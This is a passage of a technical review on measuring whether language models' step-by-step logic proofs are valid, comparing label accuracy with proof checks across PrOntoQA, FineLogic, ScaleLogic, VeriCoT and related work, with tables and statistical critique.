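### Two attempted remedies

Greedy decoding commits the model to a single trace, so a wrong turn might only reflect an unlucky early choice. To test this, Saparov and He tried self-consistency, which samples many traces for a question and combines them. They drew 40 traces per question, with settings that sometimes let the model choose a less probable word, and parsed each trace into formulas. A trace of n tokens received the weight

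w = exp[(1/n) · Σ log p(token | everything before it)],

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. They then added up the weights of all traces that parsed to the same proof and chose the proof with the highest total.

This raised valid proof accuracy only from 0.545 to 0.56. In one printed example, which suggests why the gain was so small, the model assigned a higher probability to a wrong proof than to a correct one. The question is whether Polly is angry, and the proof should end with "Each yumpus is angry. Polly is angry". A trace that ended this way had a weight of 0.954. Another trace, with a weight of 0.978, continued past "yumpus" to "rompus", used the made-up rule "Rompuses are not angry" and answered "False". Saparov and He infer that other methods of finding more probable traces, such as beam search, which keeps several candidates open,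 would not help with planning either.

The other remedy replaced the direct proofs in the prompt's solved examples with traces that explored a wrong branch and then backed out of it, as in a depth-first search. This was meant to teach the model to recover from its own wrong turns. Valid proof accuracy was 0.55, again almost the same as before.

Both tests used only 100 questions, all in the hardest fictional setting. At that sample size, a gain of less than about eleven percentage points over the original result could easily be noise, so the tests rule out a large improvement but not a modest one.

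### Label accuracy as a stand-in for proof accuracy

Label accuracy is easier to measure than proof accuracy, which requires a parser and a restricted kind of English. Saparov and He plotted label accuracy against each of their four measures of proof accuracy, with one point for each of the 48 settings. Label accuracy correlated poorly with the strict and broad measures, better with the "skip" measure, and best with the valid measure, which is the most permissive. They conclude that label accuracy is a good measure of reasoning ability, and that the models were reasoning rather than relying on heuristics.

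There is a good case for relying on label accuracy. The strict measure fails a trace that omits an obvious line, even though the conclusion is just as justified without it. Label accuracy tracked the measures that permit skipped lines better than those that don't, as expected if the model reached its answers by deduction and sometimes skipped lines. The distractor also removed the easiest way to get the label without a proof. For someone who only wants to know which of two settings is harder, label accuracy on PrOntoQA is probably adequate.

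However, the points are averages over 400 questions, and a correlation between averages doesn't show that right labels and right proofs occur in the same answers. Suppose a model finds a valid proof for a share p of the questions, labels those correctly, and guesses on the rest. Its label accuracy is then

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

This is linear in p, so label accuracy and proof accuracy would correlate perfectly across settings, even though half of the failed proofs would come with a correct label. At p = 0.545, label accuracy would be about 77%, and almost 30% of the correct labels would come without a valid proof. For a weak model with p = 0.1, about 80% of the correct labels would come without one.

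The gap between proof accuracy and label accuracy would distinguish this case. If a setting had 54.5% valid proofs and also about 54.5% right labels, most failed proofs must have ended in wrong labels. That would be evidence that the label goes with the trace, which a high correlation alone can't provide.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Saparov and He take the correlation as a sign both that the permissive measure is the best measure of reasoning and that label accuracy measures reasoning well. But the correlation could have another cause. The 48 settings range from small models that mostly failed to a large model on one-hop questions, and harder questions or weaker models would lower almost any two scores together.

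The correlation applies to questions from which the authors had already removed a shortcut by adding a distractor sentence. When only that sentence was missing, label accuracy was useless as a measure of deduction. Researchers who want to rely on labels first need to know that no such shortcut remains, and on a new dataset they usually find out by inspecting the traces.

*LAMBADA* reports a test where shortcuts did remain. It tested PaLM 540B, a large Google model, on ProofWriter questions that take up to five hops. In a random sample of 50 questions that the model had labeled correctly, only 28% of the traces contained a correct proof. The most common problem, in 48% of the traces, was a made-up fact or rule. One question asked whether the bear likes the cow. The model wrote that the facts state this and answered "True". The facts do not state it, though it can be proved from them in several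 steps.

ProofWriter's questions contained regularities that often made such answers correct. Statements with the word "not" were mostly false, and those without it were mostly true. In 9.2% of the questions that needed at least one hop, some rule had the statement in question as its conclusion, and the statement was true in 98.9% of those cases. A model could score well on those questions by treating the rule's conclusion as a fact, without checking its conditions. These results don't contradict the correlation on PrOntoQA, because PaLM is a different model and the questions are of a different kind. They show that the relation between labels and proofs depends on the dataset as well as the model.

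Later researchers have mostly scored the proof. *LogicTree* (2025), a method for exploring proofs, reports proof accuracy because a model can reach the right label through invented premises or spurious correlations. Like Saparov and He, its developers ignore failed attempts that are not on the path to the conclusion. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) scores the required reasoning steps separately from the answer. It notes that leading models of December 2023 sometimes wrote just "True" or "False" even when the prompt asked for reasoning, which left no proof to check.

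Existing data could settle how often the models in the PrOntoQA experiments gave the right label without a valid proof. The code repository for *PrOntoQA-OOD*, a later extension of the dataset, includes the model outputs from the original experiments and a script for analyzing them. Anyone could sort the answers into four groups, by whether the label is right and whether the proof is valid.

### From valid steps to reasoning

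Saparov and He conclude more broadly that models which make correct deductions are "generally capable of reasoning", even about fictional things. The evidence is strong for individual steps. When text-davinci-002 wrote "Alex is a tumpus" after "Alex is a zumpus" and "Zumpuses are tumpuses", it drew the right conclusion from new premises, and it could not have learned from its training data that Alex is a tumpus. If reasoning means taking steps that also work on new content, then writing that line is reasoning, whatever happens inside the model.

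A summary slide by He states that "answers are indeed derived from the reasoning steps". A valid proof with a matching label shows that the final answer follows logically from the steps, but not that the model used them to reach it. Editing the trace is one way to test whether it did, but Saparov and He analyzed the traces only as the models wrote them.

The failures are ambiguous evidence about whether the model used its trace to choose the label. In the example about Alex being fruity, the faulty trace ended with "Alex is fruity" and the label was "True", as expected if the model based the label on its last line. In the zumpus example, the last line was "Alex is feisty", which has nothing to do with being hot, and the label was again "True". The model may have guessed, or it may have picked up a pattern from the solved examples, in which the label is "True" whenever the last line and the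 query are both positive. In that case the label did depend on the trace, but on whether the last line contained "not" rather than on what the trace proved.

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (*How to think step-by-step*, 2024) studied Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, as it wrote two-hop proofs about fictional concepts. They split each proof into ten small tasks, such as choosing which rule to state next, copying it and drawing a conclusion. They then traced which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, contributed to each task. With only about 400 of its 1,024 heads active, the model kept more than 90% of its original accuracy.

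Several heads supplied the next word at the same time, taking it from different places. When the model copied a rule, they took the word from the question. When it drew a conclusion, some also took the word from the lines it had already written, so the model did use its trace, alongside other sources. Some heads took words from the solved examples, where the same made-up name has a different role, so a correct word from there is correct only by coincidence. Heads took fewer words from the examples as the proof went on.

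Dutta and colleagues found that much of this work resembles that of induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. This mechanism suits a PrOntoQA hop well. To get from "Alex is a zumpus" to "Alex is a tumpus", a model can find the sentence that begins with "Zumpuses", copy it, and attach its last word to Alex. This pattern-matching relies on the form of the sentences rather than remembered content, so it works for any names and gives the same result as modus ponens. For single hops, then, there is little contrast between reasoning and pattern-matching. At a fork, the same lookup finds two sentences about dumpuses, and the model also needs the query to choose between them. That is consistent with text-davinci-002's errors at forks, although nobody has shown that it used the same mechanism as Llama-2. The ten tasks also stop at the last line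 of the proof, so they don't show how the model produces the final "True" or "False".

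## Checking longer and freer traces on logic puzzles

PrOntoQA's checker depends on template sentences. Newer models write longer, freer text that includes assumptions, restatements and corrections, and a fixed grammar would fail to parse most of it. Two later projects, FineLogic and ScaleLogic, still check individual steps but don't need to parse every sentence. FineLogic uses a second language model to judge whether each step follows. ScaleLogic's parser reads one simple kind of sentence and skips the rest.

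### A language model as the judge

FineLogic appeared in June 2025, when Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested four models on four sets of logic questions. One set was 500 five-hop questions from PrOntoQA. The most demanding was FLD, a synthetic set whose proofs took up to 19 steps. FLD's vocabulary is random. One of its questions gives six facts about a wormhole, an introitus and a gingerroot, and four of them matter:

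- If the wormhole shines chemoimmunology and is catadromous, the introitus isn't macerative.
- The introitus is macerative, and it weighs.
- The wormhole shines chemoimmunology.
- If the wormhole isn't catadromous, the gingerroot isn't either, and it is upstager.

The task is to prove that the gingerroot isn't catadromous. The gold proof is by contradiction, a kind of proof that PrOntoQA doesn't include. It assumes that the wormhole is catadromous. The first and third facts then imply that the introitus isn't macerative, which contradicts the second. So the wormhole isn't catadromous, and the last fact gives the conclusion.

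The model has to label its steps and name the inputs of each one, as in "fact3 & assump1 -> int1", where int1 is an intermediate conclusion. FineLogic extracts the inputs and conclusion of each step and prompts GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer "true" or "false" on whether the inputs entail the conclusion. FineLogic has no list of permitted rules, so any entailment counts as valid. It uses a second prompt to check whether the step is atomic, meaning it applies a single rule.

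These two criteria come from PrOntoQA. The third, utility, required a gold proof, so Zhou and colleagues replaced it with relevance, which only requires that a later step use the conclusion. Relevance is more lenient than utility on single steps. In the zumpus trace, "Alex is a vumpus" led away from the answer but would count as relevant, because the model used it to reach "Alex is a numpus". But relevance is strict over a whole trace. A detour normally ends in a conclusion that no later step uses, so a model that explores a branch and backs out will fail.

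Zhou and colleagues checked the judge by hand on 200 steps and found it more than 98% accurate on both validity and atomicity, which means at most three wrong verdicts on each. With a sample of 200, the true accuracy could still be about 96%. They don't report how many of the 200 steps were invalid. If only a few were, a judge that marked every step valid would have scored almost as well on validity.

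Small error rates matter more when every step has to pass. A judge that is right 96% of the time would pass only 54% of flawless fifteen-step traces if its errors were independent. The judge's question also doesn't suit some steps. The wormhole proof begins with an assumption, which no premises entail, and the printed prompt has no instructions for assumptions. When PrOntoQA's checker rejected a line, a person could look for the missing rule, but GPT-4.1-mini returns a single word with no explanation.

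### Right answers with invalid steps

FineLogic's main scores are for whole traces, so one invalid step makes a trace fail on validity. The table shows some of the results next to label accuracy on FLD. "Examples" means the prompt contained a worked example. The last three rows are small models that Zhou and colleagues trained on gold proofs from FLD and PrOntoQA.

| Model | Label accuracy, FLD | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
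|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, examples | 58.3% | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples | 77.3% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples | 41.0% | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on English proofs | 67.5% | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on symbolic proofs | 63.2% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained on English proofs | 71.0% | 27.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% |

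DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, answered at least 77% of the questions correctly on each of the four sets. Even if all its fully valid traces ended in right answers, at most about one in six of its right answers had a fully valid trace. The paper doesn't name the dataset behind the last three columns, but this gap is too large for that to matter much. Answer accuracy and trace validity also rank the models differently. R1 scored ten points higher than the English-trained Llama on FLD's labels, but produced fully valid traces only a third as often.

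These numbers don't show that R1 usually guessed. The judge sees only the premises the model cites, so a true conclusion can fail if the model cites the wrong fact number. The trained models had seen thousands of proofs in this format, so some of their advantage may come from better citation. R1 also writes a long free-form trace before its answer, and the judge probably read only the formatted steps. If so, the errors may be in the write-up rather than in the reasoning that found the answer. Random judging errors can't explain much of the low pass rate, though. If the judge is 98% accurate per step, flawless traces would need about 100 steps each for the pass rate to fall to 13%.

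FineLogic's measure counts every step, whereas PrOntoQA's ignored errors off the path to the conclusion. Text-davinci-002's much higher valid proof accuracy on PrOntoQA therefore doesn't show that it was better at deduction than GPT-4o.

One of GPT-4o's printed traces reaches the right answer with a poor proof. In the puzzle, A in effect causes B, and B causes C and rules out D. The hypothesis is that A does not cause C, and GPT-4o correctly answered that it was disproved. But after deriving that D doesn't happen, it added a useless step noting that this matched another fact. It then gave the inference from B to C as a loose summary rather than an atomic step.

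Zhou and colleagues also compared four styles of training proof, one in ordinary English and three that used logical symbols. The symbolic row in the table is for the version that defines each symbol before using it. Training on symbolic proofs made atomic steps more common, and training on English proofs generally gave better label accuracy. In their abstract, they also credit English training with better results on long proofs, but this held only for Qwen. On questions that needed 16 to 19 steps, Llama got 46.0% right when trained on English proofs, 58.5% when trained on the symbolic version in the table, and 62.5% when trained on symbolic proofs without the unneeded facts.

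### What the probes add

A model might write better steps because it has learned to keep track of the proof, or because it has learned what a proof looks like. To examine the model's internal state, Zhou and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from it. They took 550 FLD questions with long proofs, recorded the network's last layer at the final token of each partial trace, and trained a logistic regression on 450 of the questions. They tested it on the other 100 and left the language model unchanged.

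One probe used the model's internal state to distinguish candidate steps the model could already derive at a given point from those that would become derivable only later. Training on English proofs raised the probe's score from 32.0 to 51.5 for Llama but only from 43.3 to 44.3 for Qwen, even though it raised Qwen's share of fully valid traces from 10.1% to 27.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Qwen's probe score may have barely changed because the base model already tracked the steps well.

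A second probe tried to distinguish the facts a proof needs from those it doesn't. Scores were low, from 0.7 to 18.5. Guessing would classify half of the individual facts correctly, so a question presumably counts as correct only if all six of its facts are classified correctly. Training on symbolic proofs without symbol definitions gave the best result for both models.

The third probe measured how many steps before the end of the proof the final answer becomes readable. Training raised this number from 8.0 to between 8.1 and 9.7 for Llama, but slightly lowered it or left it unchanged for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training mostly improves step-by-step writing and does little to help the model settle on the answer early.

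The comparison between models is more useful here than the figure of eight steps, because the paper defines that figure in two ways. In the main text, the count starts at the point after which the probe is consistently right, but in the appendix it starts the first time the probe switches from wrong to right. Under the first definition, eight steps would be strong evidence that the answer was present early. Under the second, a probe that guessed at random with even odds would score about ten steps on proofs of this length, since it would usually make such a switch within the first few steps. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to answer.

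### Auditing a model trained only on answers

Training on gold proofs directly encourages a model to write valid steps. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model whose training did not. Their puzzle generator, ScaleLogic, dates from May 2026. Saparov co-wrote both this paper and the PrOntoQA paper.

Each puzzle has four candidate statements, exactly one of which follows from the facts. The program builds a proof for each candidate backwards from the conclusion, adding rules and premises until the proof reaches a set depth. It then breaks three of the four proofs by removing one fact or rule, or flipping a "not" inside one. The broken proofs otherwise look like the sound one, so matching words doesn't reveal the answer. The properties are random five-letter strings, and the hardest version of the puzzles combines "and", "or", "not" and "for all".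 Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 puzzles from every configuration with the solver Z3, and all the labels were right.

They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each puzzle several times, and training made attempts like the successful ones more likely. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it gave the right final answer in the required format and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning steps. On the hardest puzzles, with proofs up to eight levels deep, label accuracy rose from 34% to 90% (guessing gives 25%). The average response grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens.

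To check these longer traces, Wang and colleagues had the model attempt 500 new puzzles four times each, then tested whether the 1,768 traces that ended in the right answer were logically valid and supported. They call this a proof-faithfulness audit, but it doesn't test what determined the model's answer.

The audit first uses a rule-based parser to find statements of the form "Alice is abcde" or "Alice is not abcde". The parser drops hypothetical statements, which it recognizes by words such as "suppose" and "might". A theorem prover then tests whether the puzzle's facts and rules entail each remaining assertion. Unlike PrOntoQA's checker, the audit doesn't penalize sentences it can't parse.

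For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the same audit on a copy of Qwen3-4B trained on gold proofs:

| | Trained on final answers | Trained on gold proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Assertions per trace | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that the puzzle entails | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Traces that explicitly derive the chosen answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Traces whose earlier assertions support the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

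Rewarding only answers could have produced nonsense followed by a lucky guess, but it clearly didn't here. Reinforcement learning did lower trace validity in the maze experiments discussed later. The 10.6% figure for traces without support for the answer probably overcounts bad traces, because the audit can fail traces that skip steps or choose an answer by elimination. Elimination is legitimate here because the prompt tells the model that exactly one candidate follows, so a model that rules out three can choose the fourth without proving it.

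The 94.6% does not show that the model inferred its assertions from earlier lines, because the prover tests only whether each assertion is true given the puzzle. Suppose a puzzle states that Alice is abcde, that if she is abcde she is bcdef, and that anyone who is bcdef is cdefg. A model writes, "Alice is abcde. Alice is cdefg, so Alice is bcdef." The puzzle entails all three assertions, so this trace would score 100%. But the last step reverses the second rule, and nothing in the trace justifies "Alice is cdefg". FineLogic's judge should reject the last step, because it checks the conclusion against the stated premises. The audit also counts an assertion as entailed if it repeats a given fact. Only the last row of the table tests a connection between lines, and only for the final answer.

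The audit also leaves out the 232 attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Traces that reach the right answer are likely to contain fewer errors than the rest, so 94.6% is probably too high for the model's traces in general.

The model trained on gold proofs wrote cleaner proofs but did worse on other tests. On ZebraLogic, a separate set of logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues found that the original Qwen3-4B scored 64.7%, the model trained on answers 75.1%, and the model trained on gold proofs 4.1%. The average score on eight maths and science tests rose from 49.4% to 55.7% with training on answers and fell to 24.1% with training on gold proofs. High trace validity on one kind of puzzle can therefore come from a narrow routine. Training on gold proofs doesn't always have this effect, since Zhou and colleagues' English-trained Llama improved on a set of logic questions it had never trained on.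 Wang and colleagues used far more training data and a higher learning rate, and either might explain the difference.

### From single assertions to whole traces

If 94.6% of assertions are true, it is tempting to assume that most traces are free of errors. But the traces are long. If each assertion had an independent 94.6% chance of being true, the chance that all of them in an average trace were true would be

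0.946^50.5 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. For the model trained on gold proofs, the same sum gives 0.982^6.6 ≈ 0.89. Much of the difference comes from length, since with only 6.6 assertions per trace, a rate of 94.6% would leave 69% of traces flawless.

The true share of flawless traces is probably above 6%, because errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that makes one false assertion may build others on it, which concentrates the errors in fewer traces. Wang and colleagues don't report how many traces were flawless, and the share can't be calculated from the per-assertion score. The average trace has about 2.7 false assertions, so every trace could have at least one. But if all traces were equally long and the errors fell in as few of them as possible, only 5.4% of traces would contain any.

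*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar geometric-decay model to describe how performance falls on long reasoning tasks. In its experiments, the average step at which a model first goes wrong predicts its accuracy within a domain better than its parameter count does. ScaleLogic's audit could measure the same thing by recording the position of the first false assertion in each trace.

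A trace doesn't always need to be flawless, however. Three of the four candidates in each puzzle are dead ends, and a false statement about one of them need not affect the proof of the fourth. That would explain how 89.4% of the traces could support their answers even if most contained an error somewhere. Errors about dead ends matter little when checking whether the model proved its answer, but they matter more to someone who intends to rely on the intermediate statements.

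### Accuracy on deeper puzzles

Both projects found that label accuracy falls as proofs get longer. On FLD, with an example in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.5% on questions needing at most three steps to 47.0% on those needing 16 to 19. R1's fell from 89.0% to 71.0%.

Wang and colleagues gave six larger models ScaleLogic's hardest puzzles at depths from 4 to 32, with 30 puzzles at each depth. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The other four (R1, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B), which were trained to reason at length, lasted longer, but their accuracy also fell markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5 is reported as still above chance at depth 32.

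The paper calls these frontier models, but they date from the spring of 2026 or earlier and one is a "mini" version, so the results don't show where the best current models would fail. The sample is also small. With thirty puzzles per depth, a model that guessed would score 40% or higher about one time in twenty, so a 40% score at a single depth is weak evidence that a model does better than chance. The general decline is more reliable because it appears in all six models, though the deeper puzzles also have longer prompts, which may account for part of it.

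Most practical problems may not reach these depths. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, 2025) compared the complexity that reasoning models could handle with that of large real-world knowledge graphs and proof collections. Most of the real examples were within the models' range, but a minority were far more complex.

More training seems to overcome the models' decline with depth. The number of training steps Qwen3-4B needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for plain if-then puzzles and 2.60 for the hardest version. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training for the plain puzzles and six times as much for the hardest.

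The trained models also help test the two hypotheses, since a model that matches patterns should fail abruptly on proofs longer than those it trained on. When trained on the hardest puzzles, which went no deeper than 14, the small model still got 40% right at depth 28. Its performance fell to chance at about three times the training depth. So the model had learned something that carried over to longer proofs, but not a procedure it could repeat indefinitely.

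## Translating ordinary prose into logic with VeriCoT

FLD and ScaleLogic puzzles state every fact and rule that a proof needs, but ordinary arguments leave many of them out. For example, an argument might say that Charlie was born in 2005, so he was at most 18 in 2023. Readers fill in the rule that connects birth years with ages without noticing, but a formal check fails without that rule because the conclusion doesn't follow from the birth year alone.

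VeriCoT, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services released in November 2025, tries to check arguments of this kind by having a language model translate the steps and supply the missing premises. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, for both tasks. A step counts as valid if Z3 can confirm the entailment, however many rules that takes, and a single failed step fails the trace.

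### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT keeps a list of established formulas, which is empty at the start, and takes each step of the trace through these stages:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula, reusing the symbols it defined for earlier steps. If those aren't enough, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still has no formula, the step is "untranslatable".
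2. Z3 tests whether the established formulas rule out the new one. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the established formulas entail the new one. If they do, the step passes and joins the list.
4. If neither is the case, the language model looks for supporting premises in the question, in any document that comes with it, or in common sense. It translates them and drops any that conflict with the list.
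5. Optionally, a model acting as judge assesses the premises. For a premise from a document, it decides whether the text supports it. For one from common sense, it decides whether the premise is acceptable in context.
6. Z3 tests the step again with the premises added. If the step now follows, it passes, and it joins the list along with its premises. If not, it is "ungrounded".

The formulas can include simple arithmetic as well as properties and relations, so VeriCoT can handle ages, dates and sums of money.

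### Charlie's benefits

The main example in *VeriCoT* asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document states that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The trace has four steps (∃y means "for some y"):

| Step | Formula | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same formula, from the question |
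| Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x,y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)), from common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)) | The same rule with "< 21" instead of "≤ 18", from the document |
| Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023 | Qualifies(charlie) | None |

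For the age step, the added premise gives age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18. The rule about children aged 18 or younger follows from the document because anyone at most 18 is also under 21. The conclusion then follows from the statements already on the list.

The paper wrongly states that if the trace had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the age premise. That premise sets only an upper limit, and if Charlie were 14, he would be both at most 18 and at most 15. By the paper's own definitions the step is ungrounded, because "at most 18" doesn't entail "at most 15". A contradiction would require a lower limit, such as the rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year, minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

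A verdict of "contradiction" means the premises refute the step, while "ungrounded" means only that VeriCoT didn't find enough support for it. The faulty trace would still reach the right answer, because someone who is at most 15 is also under 21.

### Pass rate and precision

The researchers tested VeriCoT on 400 questions from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions with accompanying research abstracts from BioASQ, and 367 questions about US tax law from SARA. All figures in the table are percentages. The row for failed traces doesn't appear in the paper but follows from its other figures.

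| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that pass | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Precision | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Label accuracy, all traces | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Label accuracy, failed traces | 61 | 80 | 79 |
| Traces that pass without generated premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Precision here means the share of passing traces that end in the right answer. The paper doesn't measure how many passing traces have sound reasoning. If VeriCoT mistranslated a bad step and passed it, and the final answer happened to be right, the trace would still count in favor of its precision.

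*VeriCoT* describes passing as a strong predictor of a right answer. This is true on ProofWriter, where 94% of passing traces and 61% of failing ones had the right answer. On BioASQ the figures are 84% and 80%, and only about 86 traces passed, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap on SARA is about eight points, but only about 56 traces passed, so it is also too uncertain to rely on.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the generated premises. Without them, only about two of the 367 SARA traces passed, even though this version of the check was more lenient about steps based on the document or on common sense, which only had to be consistent with the rest. Results also collapsed on ProofWriter, whose questions state all their facts and rules, because the "generated premises" include those that the model takes from the question.

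### Why a sound argument can fail

Most failures were ungrounded steps. In one ProofWriter example, the question is whether the mouse visits the rabbit. In the trace, the mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, so the mouse visits the rabbit. Each of these inferences follows from a rule in the question. But the trace also includes the claim that no other eating relationships exist, and VeriCoT failed the trace because it found no support for that claim.

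The aside is false, since the question includes the statement that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT reported it as ungrounded rather than as a contradiction because it adds premises only when a step needs them, and it hadn't added the one about the rabbit. PrOntoQA's checker would have ignored the error, which isn't on the path to the conclusion.

A SARA trace failed because it included a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The formulas can't express possibility, so the step couldn't be translated, although the conclusion didn't depend on it. The model then deleted the remark, and the trace passed. A checker like this can therefore reject a sound trace just because it includes a caveat.

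A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning unless we know what caused the failures. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with right answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. They take this as a sign that models often reach right answers by unsound routes. They may be right, but the totals don't separate invalid steps from mistranslated ones. Cao and colleagues also describe VeriCoT's method of extracting logic as uncertain.

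*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tried to tell the two apart. Its system translates each step into Prolog twice, once directly and once after restating it more strictly. If the two versions differ in what the step claims, or if the failure disappears after a harmless rewrite, the system attributes the failure to the translation.

Before this auditing, 46.6% of cases failed. Malformed Prolog accounted for 20.1 percentage points and programs that didn't run properly for another 5.5, so more than half of the failures came from the translation. After several rounds of auditing, the pass rate had risen from 53.4% to 81.4%.

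Malformed code is the easiest translation error to catch, though. If a translation runs but misrepresents the step, the error can be caught only if the two versions disagree, and the same model writes both. On 240 human-audited traces, Cui and colleagues report an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a detector's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If the two were equal, about three in ten positive verdicts would be wrong, and the detector would miss about three in ten true cases. Cui and colleagues call the traces they want to identify "faithful", but they mean only that the answer is right and the trace has no detectable flaw.

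### The missing-premise problem

VeriCoT's central difficulty is that a checker allowed to add premises can make any consistent step pass, and better translation would not change this. Let K be everything established so far and F a new step that K doesn't rule out. Adding F itself as a premise creates no contradiction, and F then follows trivially. Adding "if K, then F" is less obvious and also works every time. For example, "Charlie is at most 15" would pass if the model supplied the premise that Charlie has not yet turned 16.

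Logic alone can't rule out using a step as its own premise, because this is sometimes legitimate. The first step about Charlie is identical to its premise, which is fine because it appears in the question. Z3 receives only the formula, so it can't distinguish a fact in the question from a claim the model made up.

The tax trace has a more doubtful case, a step claiming that a section of the tax code covers all agricultural labor. VeriCoT supported this step with a premise it labeled as common sense, that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. The premise has the same formula as the step's main formula. The reference text states only that the section applies to agricultural labor, and whether that includes every case is a legal question.

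So the verdict depends on which premises the language model proposes and on whether the judge rejects the bad ones. But the judge may not have affected the main results. It is an optional stage, and *VeriCoT* uses the same initial pass rates for the versions with and without it, so a trace could apparently pass without the judge's approval.

When the judge did assess the premises, it accepted most of them. Depending on the dataset, it rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the source as supported by it. It rated 84% to 93% of the commonsense premises as acceptable, but only 77% to 81% as necessary. Like FineLogic's verdicts on steps, these ratings come from a language model. On SARA the judge rejected about 16% of the commonsense premises, so a trace that relies on several of them could easily include a bad one.

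Supplied premises can also make a reasonable trace fail. One BioASQ question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to the source, such channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), but large molecules can also get through a type of connexin channel called Cx43. VeriCoT translated the 1,000 daltons as a strict limit and added a common-sense premise that large therapeutic molecules weigh more. The trace's conclusion was that hemichannels let such molecules through, so VeriCoT reported a contradiction, although the statements in the source were already in tension.

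The model then revised the trace, and the paper reports that the new version passed. But its premises still apply the limit to all hemichannels, count Cx43 channels as hemichannels, and allow large molecules through Cx43 channels. These can all be true only if there are no Cx43 channels or no large molecules. Z3 finds no contradiction because the formulas don't state that large molecules exist.

Whether an unstated premise is a flaw depends on the task. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) discuss a model that was told someone named Miracle is community-oriented and inferred that Miracle is not self-centered, and therefore selfless. They count this as an error because their questions require deduction from the stated premises alone. SymDiag's definition of a flawed trace also includes missing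 premises. VeriCoT could supply the missing links as common sense and pass the same argument. Its results without generated premises suggest that requiring every premise to be stated would fail nearly every argument in law or medicine.

### Making the model state its premises

Another approach is to have the reasoning model write down what it assumes. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) asked models to divide each step into three parts: the premises and earlier conclusions it uses, any background assumptions, and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates these parts into logic, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from the rest. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the assumptions are acceptable, so the method still needs a judge.

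LogicTrack checks each step as the model writes it and has the model rewrite any step that scores too low. Across eight datasets, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, and its label accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. About a third of the questions still had a right answer without a fully verified trace. This is partly by design, because after two failed attempts at a step, LogicTrack accepts the better one and moves on.

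The results on PrOntoQA suggest that many steps that fail verification are valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, yet 64.3% of its steps failed verification, or 46.7% with LogicTrack's retries. A model that reasoned badly in most of its steps would be unlikely to get nearly every answer right on questions with distractors. Formatting and translation errors probably account for much of the failure, even though PrOntoQA's sentences are simple.

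Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning in prose and then summarize it as a list of records, which removes the need for a separate translator. Each record contains a label, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion in formal notation, and the name of the rule applied. The questions come from a synthetic set called ProverQA and give every premise in both English and formal notation. A prover can then check each record separately.

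They trained one version with rewards for right answers only. Another version earned the full reward of 1 only if the answer was right and every record passed, and 0.3 if the answer was right but some record failed. On the hard questions, the results were:

| | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Rewarded for answers | 91.3% | 22.0% |
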